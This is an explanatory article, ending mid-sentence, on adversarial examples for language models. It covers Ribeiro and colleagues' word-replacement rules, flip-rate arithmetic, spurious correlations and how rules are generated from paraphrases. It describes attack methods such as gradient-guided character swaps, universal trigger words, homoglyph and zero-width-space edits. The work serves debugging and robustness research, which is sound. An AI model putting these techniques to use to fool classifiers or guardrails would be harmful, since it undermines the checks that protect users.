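# From single adversarial examples to general word-replacement rules: finding and repairing systematic errors in language models

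## Adversarial examples for text and what a replacement rule is

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Some of the earliest cases, in 2004, involved spam filters, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). Researchers working on image recognition coined the term about ten years later, and methods for language followed.

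In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested a reading-comprehension model called BiDAF on a paragraph about high-profile cases that had brought "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When the question was "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When it was "What's been the result of this publicity?", the model wrongly answered "teacher misconduct", even though the contraction doesn't change the question's meaning.

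To check whether one such failure was a fluke, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the edit as a rule that a program can apply to any question: What VBZ → What's. VBZ is a part-of-speech tag, a label for a word's grammatical class. It marks a third-person singular present-tense verb, so the rule matches both "What is" and "What has". On questions held back from training, the rule turned 2% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. The model answered "Trade unions" to "What is the NASUWT?" but "Teachers in Wales" to "What's the NASUWT?"

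The tag also matches "causes", so the same rule would shorten "What causes rain?" to "What's rain?", which is a different question. Such a rule usually preserves meaning, but someone has to check how often it does.

### Classifiers, access and oversensitivity

Much of the evidence on such failures concerns text classifiers, programs that assign a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "business" or "technology" for a news article. Classifiers are still in use. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, note that developers now place them around chatbots as guardrails, for instance to catch a bot that is giving financial advice by accident. A question-answering model returns words instead of a label, but its answers can also be right or wrong, so the definitions below apply to both kinds of model.

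People who look for adversarial examples have different levels of access to the model. With white-box access, in NIST's definition, they know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. With black-box access, they know little or nothing beyond the model's responses to their queries. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses white-box access to compute the gradient of the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, with respect to each character of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate which single character swap would increase the loss most, without trying every swap. Ribeiro and colleagues instead generated paraphrases, meaning rewordings that keep the sense, and queried the model with them until its answer changed. This method needs no gradients, so it works on a model somebody else owns, and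 the edits it finds are already in ordinary language.

They were looking for oversensitivity, in which a model changes its prediction in response to an edit that should not matter. The term comes from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which contrasts it with the opposite fault, overstability, in which a model treats two inputs as the same when their meanings differ. An overstable model might read "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as an answer to a question about where Tesla moved in 1880. Jia and Liang tested for overstability by adding a distracting sentence to the paragraph and leaving the question unchanged. A rule such as What VBZ → What's can only expose oversensitivity, because it assumes that the correct answer stays the same.

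### Why text has no imperceptible edit

Image researchers could define a harmless edit by its size. A picture is a grid of numbers, and a program can shift every number by an amount too small for the eye to notice, so the picture still shows the same thing. Text consists of separate symbols, and Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) state in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that adding imperceptible noise to it is impossible. The size of an edit to text is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes only one word but reverses the sentiment, so a model's prediction should change too.

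Edits that exploit the way computers encode characters are a partial exception. The catalogue of text edits in *perturber* (Tran, 2026), compiled at IBM Research, includes swapping a Latin "a" for the identical-looking Cyrillic letter and inserting zero-width spaces between characters. A reader sees no difference, but the model receives different tokens, the chunks of text it processes. These edits are closer to spoofing than to anything a user would type by habit.

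So the choice is among edits that people can see, which differ in kind. Ribeiro and colleagues show a character-level edit to the publicity question, "What haL been the result of this publicity?", which draws the same wrong answer from BiDAF as the contraction does. They call the result nonsensical, which is a little strong as a general description of character edits, because readers mostly cope with them. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to sort news articles by topic, median accuracy was 87.49% on clean texts and 85.71% on texts with altered characters. A better objection to "haL" is that hardly anyone would write it, so repairing that failure would help few users, whereas people write "What's been" every day.

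Researchers use different tests for whether an edit preserves meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) require that it leave the expected answer unchanged and remove nothing that a solver needs. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) require equivalent truth conditions, so that the old and new sentences are true in the same circumstances. They had a language model swap words for synonyms and tested 23 models on the results. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points on average. Some of that drop probably reflects lost terminology rather than oversensitivity. In their sample item, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Their result on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, is cleaner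 because they left the answer string in the passage untouched. Most models still lost between 3 and 6 points of exact-match accuracy.

BiDAF is long obsolete, but oversensitivity persisted in two leading commercial models of 2025, which Romanou and colleagues tested on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging word-level edit, such as typos or misplaced spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points on average and GPT-5 lost 9.32. The most damaging paraphrase barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, which lost 0.38 points, while GPT-5 lost 5.66. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, which may have made the edits look more damaging. The old edits also remain in use as tests. Tran's catalogue contains both contractions and the change from "color" to "colour", which Ribeiro and colleagues had used as a rule in 2018.

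### Counting what a rule does

A local adversarial example is a single input with a slight change that alters the model's prediction but not the correct answer. If the changed input is also a paraphrase of the original, Ribeiro and colleagues call it a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. Formally, x′ is an SEA for x when x and x′ mean the same thing and f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the model.

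A replacement rule a → c replaces the pattern a with c in every input where a occurs. A rule that usually preserves meaning and causes errors on many inputs is called a semantically equivalent adversarial rule (SEAR).

A flip is a prediction that was correct before the edit and is wrong after it. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead use "flip" for an edit that replaces one character with another. Coverage is the share of inputs to which a rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues use "coverage" more narrowly, for the inputs on which a rule causes a mistake.

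A rule's flip rate can be calculated in two ways. The conditional flip rate divides the number of flips by the number of correct predictions on inputs that the rule matches, and measures how dangerous the rule is where it applies. The overall flip rate divides the same number of flips by all predictions that were correct before the edit, and measures how much damage the rule does across the whole dataset.

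Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly. A rule matches 1,000 of the questions (10%), and the model answered 800 of those correctly. If the rule flips 22% of those 800 answers, it flips 176, which is an overall flip rate of 2.2% (176 out of 8,000). A second rule that matches every question and also flips 176 correct answers has the same overall flip rate, but it flips only 2.2% of the correct answers it applies to, compared with 22% for the first rule.

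| | Rule matching 10% of inputs | Rule matching all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs matched | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct before the edit, among those matched | 800 | 8,000 |
| Flips | 176 | 176 |
| Conditional flip rate | 22% | 2.2% |
| Overall flip rate | 2.2% | 2.2% |

A developer would treat these two rules differently. The narrow rule points to a particular weakness, because more than one in five correct answers become wrong when the pattern changes. The broad rule may only show that a few correct answers are so fragile that any change to the text would make them wrong.

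Multiplying coverage by the conditional rate (10% × 22% = 2.2%) works here because the model is as accurate on the matched questions as on the rest. If it had answered only 600 of the 1,000 matched questions correctly, but still 8,000 in total, the same 22% would give 132 flips and an overall rate of 1.65%.

The number of flips also differs from the fall in accuracy, because an edit can make wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong. One of Tran's edits swaps easily confused words, such as "of" and "off". When a question became "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", one model changed its answer from the correct "Wind" to "Snow". Over the 1,172 questions of a school-science test, the edit lowered accuracy by 0.85 points on average, or about ten questions, yet around fifty answers changed on each model. If all fifty moved between right and wrong, roughly thirty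 became wrong and twenty became right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports the same effect for logic problems, where accuracy stayed nearly constant as edits accumulated but individual predictions kept flipping.

The attack success rate also can't be compared directly with a rule's overall flip rate, though the two have the same denominator. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of originally correct predictions that an attack flips. In its tests on Bangla sentiment classifiers, one word-substitution method reached 54.2%. That does not make the method 27 times as serious as a rule with a rate of 2%, because the attack searches for a new edit for each input, while the rule applies the same edit to every input. A high attack success rate shows that failures are easy to find, but not whether they have anything in common.

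### What a rule offers that a list does not

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys how people repair language models, and it counts work as debugging only if it fixes or mitigates a fault after finding it. A list of local examples is hard to use for repair because somebody has to read each entry, guess what it shares with the others, and hope that the guess covers inputs not on the list. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the effort of going through a dataset example by example as a main limitation of working locally. They class replacement rules as global explanations, though of a restricted sort, since a rule reveals a weakness without explaining how the whole model works.

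A rule is short enough that someone who has never seen the model can understand it. For example, What NOUN → Which NOUN turns "What color is the jet?" into "Which color is the jet?". A program can apply the rule to any text, so a developer can count how many predictions it flips on next month's questions or on the next version of the model. People can also reject a bad rule, which discards every failure it generated at once. Participants in the 2018 experiments rejected a rule that turned "are" into "is" because it produced questions like "Where is the water bottles?". If a rule passes inspection, a developer can use it to rewrite training questions and keep the original answers, which gives new labelled examples without paying anyone to label them.

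### Shared causes or separate accidents

Replacement rules are useful only if failures are related. One hypothesis is that many failures share a few causes, so a rule drawn from some of them will produce others on inputs nobody has examined. The rival hypothesis is that each failure depends on the particular sentence and paragraph, and on how close the model already was to a different answer. In that case, a rule would describe a coincidence, and repairing it would leave most other failures unfixed.

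This question first came up in image research. Early methods computed a separate perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, instead looked for one faint pattern of pixel changes to add to every picture. They computed it from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. Across six networks of the time, it changed the predicted label on between 78% and 94% of the new images. Earlier failures had seemed specific to each picture at least partly because researchers had searched for them one picture at a time. But the pattern looked like meaningless noise to a person and was unlikely to appear outside a deliberate attack, so it was much less useful to a developer than a sentence edit is.

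Xu and colleagues similarly found that many different adversarial sentences produced by existing text attacks relied on the same word. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier file business news under technology. This supports a shared cause, though the evidence is limited because the attacks could put the word wherever it did the most harm in each sentence, which a replacement rule cannot do.

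Results on BiDAF give the rival hypothesis some support. Doubling the question mark at the end of a question, an edit with no linguistic content, flipped 3% of the model's correct answers, compared with 2% for the contraction rule. Some of those answers were evidently so fragile that almost any edit would have changed them. Nearly every question ends in a question mark, so the flip rate among questions the doubling rule matches is also about 3%. The contraction rule matches far fewer questions, so its rate among those must be higher than 2%. Telling a specific fault from general fragility requires knowing how much higher.

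## Why one replacement can cause errors on many inputs

For a very simple text classifier, a little arithmetic shows which inputs a replacement rule will flip. Suppose a program sorts film reviews into positive and negative by giving each word w a fixed weight θ_w. Words that appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training have positive weights, and words that appeared mostly in unfavourable ones have negative weights. The score of a review with n words is the average of their weights:

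score = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_n) / n

A score above zero means "positive" and a score below zero means "negative". The distance from zero is the margin. Replacing one word w with another word w′ leaves the other n − 1 weights as they were, so the score shifts by

(θ_w′ − θ_w) / n

This expression depends on the length of the review but not on the words that stay the same. The label changes whenever the replacement shifts the score towards zero by more than the margin.

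With the invented weights θ_film = +0.5 and θ_movie = −0.5, the rule film → movie shifts the score of every ten-word review that contains "film" once by −1.0/10, or −0.1. A favourable review with a score of 0.05 drops to −0.05 and its label changes from positive to negative, while one with a score of 0.4 drops to 0.3 and keeps its label. The same replacement lowers the score by only 0.025 in a 40-word review, but by 0.5 in a two-word review.

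The shared-cause and separate-accident hypotheses about failures are both partly right for this classifier. All the flips come from the same gap between two weights, so the rule will also flip new ten-word reviews with scores between 0 and 0.1. But any other edit that lowers a score by 0.1 would flip those reviews too. A high conditional flip rate could therefore mean that the gap is wide or that many reviews have scores close to zero.

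The direction of the flips is more informative. In this classifier, replacing "film" with "movie" lowers every score, so it can only turn positive labels into negative ones, and replacing "movie" with "film" can only turn negative labels into positive ones. If the reviews were merely fragile, each rule should produce some flips in both directions.

### Directions in the 2018 sentiment rules

The sentiment model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested is similar to this simple classifier. It was a fastText model, which averages learned word vectors and applies a linear layer to the result, so each word adds a fixed amount to the score. They trained it on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and tested it on IMDB sentences.

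In the examples Ribeiro and colleagues published, the predictions changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic. Replacing "movie" with "film" changed the prediction for "Yeah, the movie pretty much sucked" from negative to positive, and replacing "film" with "movie" changed the prediction for "Excellent film" from positive to negative. This is weak evidence because they published only two examples for each rule. Counting the changes in each direction across all the affected reviews would be a better test. They were surprised that such strongly worded reviews flipped at all. Averaging makes this less surprising, because "film" is half the words in "Excellent film".

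A difference in word weights doesn't explain the errors caused by the rule this → that. The rule changed the prediction for "Now this is a movie I really dislike" from negative to positive, and for "The camera really likes her in this movie" from positive to negative. If each word had a fixed weight, replacing "this" with "that" could only move scores in one direction.

The likely explanation is that the model also had weights for bigrams (pairs of adjacent words). The swap turns "this is" into "that is" in the first sentence and "this movie" into "that movie" in the second. A ten-word text has nine pairs, so its score is an average of 19 weights. Suppose "this" and "that" have equal weights, but "that is" scores 0.4 more than "this is" and "that movie" scores 0.4 less than "this movie". If the other pairs make no difference, the rule raises the first sentence's score by about 0.02 and lowers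 the second's by the same amount. A narrower rule, this movie → that movie, would behave more consistently because the word after "this" is always "movie".

### Words missing from the training data

A replacement can also cause errors by introducing a word that was absent from the model's training data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a visual question-answering model, which answers questions about a picture. Its training questions all began with "what", "where", "when", "who", "why" or "how". The rule What NOUN → Which NOUN introduced an unfamiliar opening word and changed the model's answer about the colour of a jet from "Gray" to "White". Training adjusts the weights only for words that occur in the data, so a missing word either keeps an arbitrary starting value or shares a single stand-in entry with all other unknown words. In both cases, every question the rule matches loses something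 the model relied on.

They attribute the failures under color → colour to a probable American bias in data collection, but don't report how often each spelling occurs. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms in newer models' training data. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the occurrences in six collections of pretraining text. American forms of all kinds made up 76% in 21 datasets for later stages of training.

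A large language model has seen "colour" many times, so the explanation from missing words no longer strictly applies. But all ten models that Nayeem and Rafiei checked still gave British forms a lower probability than American ones in otherwise identical text, even when both forms had the same number of tokens. This difference does not by itself imply wrong answers, since a model can assign "colour" a slightly lower probability and still answer correctly.

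### Should single words predict labels?

Even a common word can mislead a model if it occurs more often with one label in the training data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label. They call a task with this property a competency problem. With two labels, the condition is p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every word x_i. Even "amazing" should be uninformative by itself, because it can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence.

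Real datasets violate this condition because the people who write and select the examples have habits. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative examples, but an annotator discards a fraction r of the negative examples that contain it. Then 1 − r negative examples remain for each positive one, so the positive share of examples containing "amazing" is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, that is 67%.

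Collecting more data from the same annotator leaves the share at 67% but makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues flag a word that appears n times if the share of those appearances with one label exceeds 1/2 + z/(2√n), where z sets how strict the test is. With z = 5, the threshold is 75% for a word that appears 100 times and 52.5% for a word that appears 10,000 times.

Common words can therefore correlate detectably with a label. Gardner and colleagues studied SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The two words with the strongest statistical link to "neutral" were "for" and "to". The researchers then fed single words to a classifier trained on SNLI. On average, it gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one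 of the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than when it was one of 50 weakly linked words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs may not show how a model treats the same words inside a sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the condition treats harmless and harmful correlations alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The link between "pizza" and praise is the one that will fail when the reviewers change. Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that making every word uninformative requires a perfect balance that real text almost never has. He concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

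A person who accepts the replacement rule film → movie as harmless is asserting that the label should not depend on which of the two words appears. But such rules can miss other kinds of errors. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most misleading correlations in language tasks involve features that the label does partly depend on. For example, a model might rely too heavily on "not", and a rule that swaps one neutral word for another would never reveal this.

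Balancing the data word by word would not remove the problem either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model could still memorise the word pairs and then read "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". The this → that failures look like the same problem in a real model. If the pairs were balanced too, a model could learn nothing from this set. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think balancing is the wrong goal, because a reader needs default assumptions when the context gives little information. Their objections apply to using the condition to build datasets, not to the explanation of how neutral words acquire misleading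 weights.

### "Features, not bugs"

Two years earlier, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) made a related claim about images. It defines a feature as any number computed from the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed. Some useful features, such as faint patterns that people cannot see, are not robust. Training for accuracy alone rewards a model for using these features too, and an attacker can then reverse them with a tiny change to the input.

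The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training picture very slightly so that a trained network put it in a randomly chosen class, then labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a fresh network trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The second network must have learned something about real photographs from the alterations, which would have been impossible if they had only exploited quirks of the first network.

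Ilyas and colleagues left open the possibility that other adversarial examples have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the experiment and measured how common those other examples are. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether pictures that fooled the original also changed the copies' outputs. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3 steps out of 255, about 40% of the successful pictures barely affected the copies. At 8 steps, only 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues call such pictures bugs, meaning blind spots of one network. When they built training sets from pictures that did not affect the copies, a new network did about as well as guessing.

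Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one style of training. The features were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture.

These experiments all used images, so they support the account of text failures only by analogy. The analogy works best for a word like "film". If the word correlates with favourable reviews, it is a useful feature, and a swap that readers find neutral breaks the correlation. Crawford and colleagues' results also suggest that no single explanation covers every failure. Some failures come from patterns in the data and others from chance properties of a single trained model, and the proportions depend on the kind of edit.

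### When a word's effect depends on its neighbours

The averaging classifier is a favourable case for replacement rules, because each word has the same weight everywhere. Contextual models compute a different internal representation of a word for each sentence, so they have no fixed θ_film. The nearest equivalent is an approximation:

shift ≈ (e_w′ − e_w) · g(x)

Here e_w and e_w′ are the model's input vectors for the two words. The gradient g(x) measures how strongly the score of input x responds to a small change at that position. In the averaging classifier, g is the same for all texts of a given length. In a contextual model, it varies with the surrounding words, so a swap may raise one input's score and lower another's. The rule then has no consistent effect and flips only inputs that were already close to the decision boundary, where the label changes.

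How much g varies in practice has to be measured. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) averaged gradients over many inputs to search for a single word that would cause errors wherever they added it. On SNLI, putting "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to below 1% on three models of the time. One of the three used ELMo, which gives a word different vectors in different contexts, and Wallace and colleagues had left that model out of the search. "Nobody" arguably changes the meaning, but "championship" did almost as much damage. So a word can have nearly the same effect across inputs even in a contextual model. However, these were the most damaging words the search could find, and an ordinary synonym swap is much milder.

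*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested more directly whether contextual models use the correlations in their training data. In MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears, but this doesn't prove that a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. The study used a language model to rewrite examples without such patterns while keeping their meaning, then measured whether the classifier gave less probability to the label associated with the pattern. BERT, a contextual model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor, relied on six and was unaffected by patterns tied to contradiction that BERT used.

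The test found no pattern in the sentiment data that the model relied on. This counts against assuming that a rule like film → movie would work on a contextual model, although the test covered only patterns that another language model had proposed. A correlation in the data is a reason to try a rule, but we have to edit the input to find out whether the model depends on that correlation.

Measuring probabilities also avoids crediting a rule with flipped predictions that almost any edit would have caused. Ribeiro and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing sets of rules that caused errors on different inputs. A developer could go further by applying a meaningless edit to the inputs that a rule matches, and counting only the flips the rule causes beyond those from the meaningless edit as evidence of a specific fault.

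### Shortcuts in large language models

Large language models can also learn to rely on grammatical patterns. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of part-of-speech tags. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question makes no sense but has the same sequence of tags as the first.

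To test this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 factual statements. Each kind of fact, such as which country a place belongs to, always appeared with its own template. They then changed the wording or used a template from another kind of fact. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions.

| Model size (parameters) | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Paraphrase | Template from another kind of fact |
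|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 91% | 90% | 53% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 91% | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 93% | 84% | 40% |

Replacing words with synonyms or even antonyms barely lowered accuracy, although the antonyms should have changed the meaning. Paraphrases with a different structure lowered it much more, though less in the larger models. If this holds more widely, rules that change the grammar of a question should cause more errors than rules that replace one noun with another. The nonsense example is not typical, because accuracy was between 13% and 24% with random words in the template. Shaib and colleagues also deliberately created the link between facts and templates, so the experiment shows that models can learn such links but not how often they learn them from ordinary training data.

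Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that they had not trained. On a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, when they reworded the instruction with synonyms, GPT-4o was 69% accurate on familiar templates and 36% accurate on unfamiliar ones. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled experiment. They counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it had not, so the method itself creates part of the gap. They call the results for both models speculative because they could not confirm what data the models were trained on. They also did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

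Other shortcuts depend on the content of a text. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on extracting patients' drug use from clinical notes. The model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of notes that recorded drinking, compared with 29% of notes that did not. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the rates to 48% and 12% but barely changed the gap between them. Notes that record drinking may also differ from the others in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the mention of drinking caused the errors.

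For questions about pictures, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best of 15 vision-language models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some patterns improved results on other patterns, so at least some of these failures probably had a common source. The fine-tuning also lowered the models' overall performance.

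## How individual failures are turned into rules

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that derives rules from individual failures, so nobody has to first notice a correlation in the training data that suggests a rule to try. The program rewords inputs that the model gets right until the model's answer changes. It turns each successful rewording into several candidate rules, discards those that often change an input's meaning, and picks a small set from the rest. A person then decides which of those rules to accept.

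### Rewording by translation

The rewordings come from machine translation. Two English sentences that share a translation in another language probably mean much the same. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with "Good movie!". One model translates it into Portuguese as "Bom filme!" and another into French as "Bon film!". Two more models translate these sentences back and assign a probability to each possible English result. "Good movie" gets 0.35, "Good film" 0.34 and "Great movie" 0.1, while the garbled "Movie good" gets 0.001. Translation models learn to write fluent English as well as to preserve meaning, so the probability reflects both. Comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) would not explicitly penalise unnatural wording.

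The method comes from Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*. If a French translation loses a detail of the original sentence, the translation back into English cannot recover it. Mallinson and colleagues therefore keep the K most probable translations, F_1 to F_K, and combine them while writing the English sentence one word at a time:

P(next word is w) = Σ_i P(F_i | x) · P(w | words so far, F_i)

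The weights P(F_i | x), rescaled to add up to one, give more influence to the more probable translations. Suppose two French translations have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the next word is "film" with probability 0.5 given the first translation and 0.1 given the second. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. With two languages, the program computes the combined probability for each language and averages the two results.

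Mallinson and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities with human similarity ratings for 26,455 pairs of words and phrases. The correlation was moderate, reaching 0.53 with German and Czech as the intermediate languages, compared with 0.41 for an older method built on tables of phrase translations. The 2018 version may have done worse, because Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models on less data. They used 2 million sentence pairs for Portuguese and 1 million for French, whereas Mallinson and colleagues had between 4.2 million and 39 million for each language.

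### Making scores comparable

The probability P(x′|x) of a paraphrase x′ given the original x can rank the paraphrases of a single sentence. It is misleading as a comparison between sentences, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. A sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide that total among them, so each gets a small share. The slides give figures for two originals:

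| Original | Output | Probability | Divided by the probability of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| good movie | good movie | 0.35 | 1 |
| good movie | good film | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| good movie | great movie | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| good | good | 0.70 | 1 |
| good | great | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| good | excellent | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Both originals allow the same swap, "good" for "great". Its raw probability is twice as high for the single word, because "good film" takes up a third of the total for the longer phrase. Once we divide by the probability that the system simply returns the original, the swap scores 0.29 in both cases. This ratio is the semantic score:

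S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

The minimum caps the score at 1 when a paraphrase is more probable than the original wording.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, give a different but compatible explanation, that dividing by P(x|x) corrects for sentence length. The probability of a sentence is a product of word probabilities, so it falls as the sentence gets longer. Dividing by P(x|x) roughly cancels the contribution of the words that stay the same.

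The program also needs a cut-off score τ, below which a paraphrase no longer counts as equivalent. Ribeiro and colleagues generated candidate adversaries, asked crowd workers whether each one meant the same as its original, and chose the τ that best separated the yeses from the noes. They measured separation by entropy, which is 0 for a group with a single verdict and 1 for an even split. Suppose workers judge ten pairs and, in order of falling score, answer yes, yes, yes, no, yes and then no five times. A cut after the fifth pair leaves four yeses and one no above it (entropy 0.72) and five noes below it (entropy 0), so the average weighted by group size is 0.36. A cut after the third pair gives 0.41, so the later cut is better.

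On the real judgements, the best value was τ = 0.0008, so a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. This threshold is less lax than it sounds because the score multiplies the effects of all the changed words. If two words are each 3% as probable as the ones they replace, S is already 0.0009. Madsen and colleagues print the cut-off as 0.8, a far stricter test that would reject "great" as a paraphrase of "good".

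Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how well the score cutoff separated the sentences workers judged equivalent from the rest. It is also not entirely clear what the workers were judging. Nie (2019), summarizing a Stanford reading group's discussion of the paper, notes that linguists have no precise definition of meaning to test against. "Semantically equivalent" here means that a sentence's score is similar to the scores of sentences that crowd workers considered equivalent.

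The search ends when the model's answer changes or the score drops below the cut-off τ. Shown a picture of a tray, the visual question-answering model correctly answered "Pink" to "What color is the tray?", but it answered "Green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?". It also answered "Green" to "How color is tray?", but that question is ungrammatical, so that failure is not useful. Nie describes this search as trial and error compared with methods that follow the model's gradient.

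### From one edit to several candidate rules

To turn a successful paraphrase of one sentence into a rule, the program must determine how much of the sentence to include. For example, when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?", the program first finds the shortest unbroken stretch of words that accounts for the difference, which gives What → Which. It then adds the neighbouring words. "What" opens the question, so its only neighbour is "color", and the result is What color → Which color.

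The longer rule is safer but says nothing about questions such as "What kind of floor is it?". The program therefore also replaces words with part-of-speech tags. It uses coarse tags such as NOUN and finer ones such as WP, which marks pronouns like "what", "who" and "whom". The original failure now gives candidates of very different breadth:

| Candidate rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| What → Which | Any question with "what" |
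| What color → Which color | "What" followed by "color" |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | "What" followed by any noun |
| WP color → Which color | Any WP pronoun followed by "color" |
| WP NOUN → Which NOUN | Any WP pronoun followed by any noun |

Each word can appear as itself, as a coarse tag or as a fine tag, so a two-word pattern has up to nine versions. A tag can appear on the right of the arrow only if it matches one on the left, because the program must copy the actual word from the input. If a pattern occurs several times in an input, the rule changes only the first occurrence.

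The program repeats this for every input in X and pools the candidate rules. Every rule comes from a real failure, so the only way to tell whether it describes a widespread fault or fits a single question is to apply it to the other inputs.

### The filter for meaning

What → Which works in "What type of road sign is shown?" but turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" and "What was I thinking?" into "Which was I thinking?". To remove such rules, the program applies each candidate to the inputs it matches and scores the results. It keeps a rule r only if

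E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ

where r(x) is the input after the replacement, and SemEq is 1 if S(x, r(x)) is at least τ and 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.1, so a rule has to preserve meaning in at least 90% of the inputs it changes.

Suppose 1,000 questions contain "what" and a noun follows it in 300 of them. If "which" reads naturally in 285 of those 300 and in none of the others, the rule What NOUN → Which NOUN preserves meaning 95% of the time and is kept. Without the tag for the next word, the rule What → Which preserves meaning only 28.5% of the time and is discarded.

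Without a strict check, this process can produce rules that change a sentence's meaning. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) uses a simpler method, collecting word pairs that changed a classifier's decision and generalising them into rules such as good [Noun] → fantastic [Noun]. The same list contains first [Noun] → second [Noun], which changes the meaning of most sentences.

A rule that matches 1,000 inputs can meet the 90% requirement and still garble 100 of them, so What VBZ → What's could pass despite making a bad edit to "What causes rain?". The next step does not count a flip if the edited input scores below τ, so bad edits do no harm as long as they score that low. But the scorer rated changed prepositions too highly and gave higher scores to common words, and people later rejected some of the rules it passed.

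### Choosing a small set

Hundreds of rules may pass the filter, and nobody wants to read them all. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a person will look at no more than B rules, and they want those rules to cause many errors on many different inputs. They choose the set R that achieves

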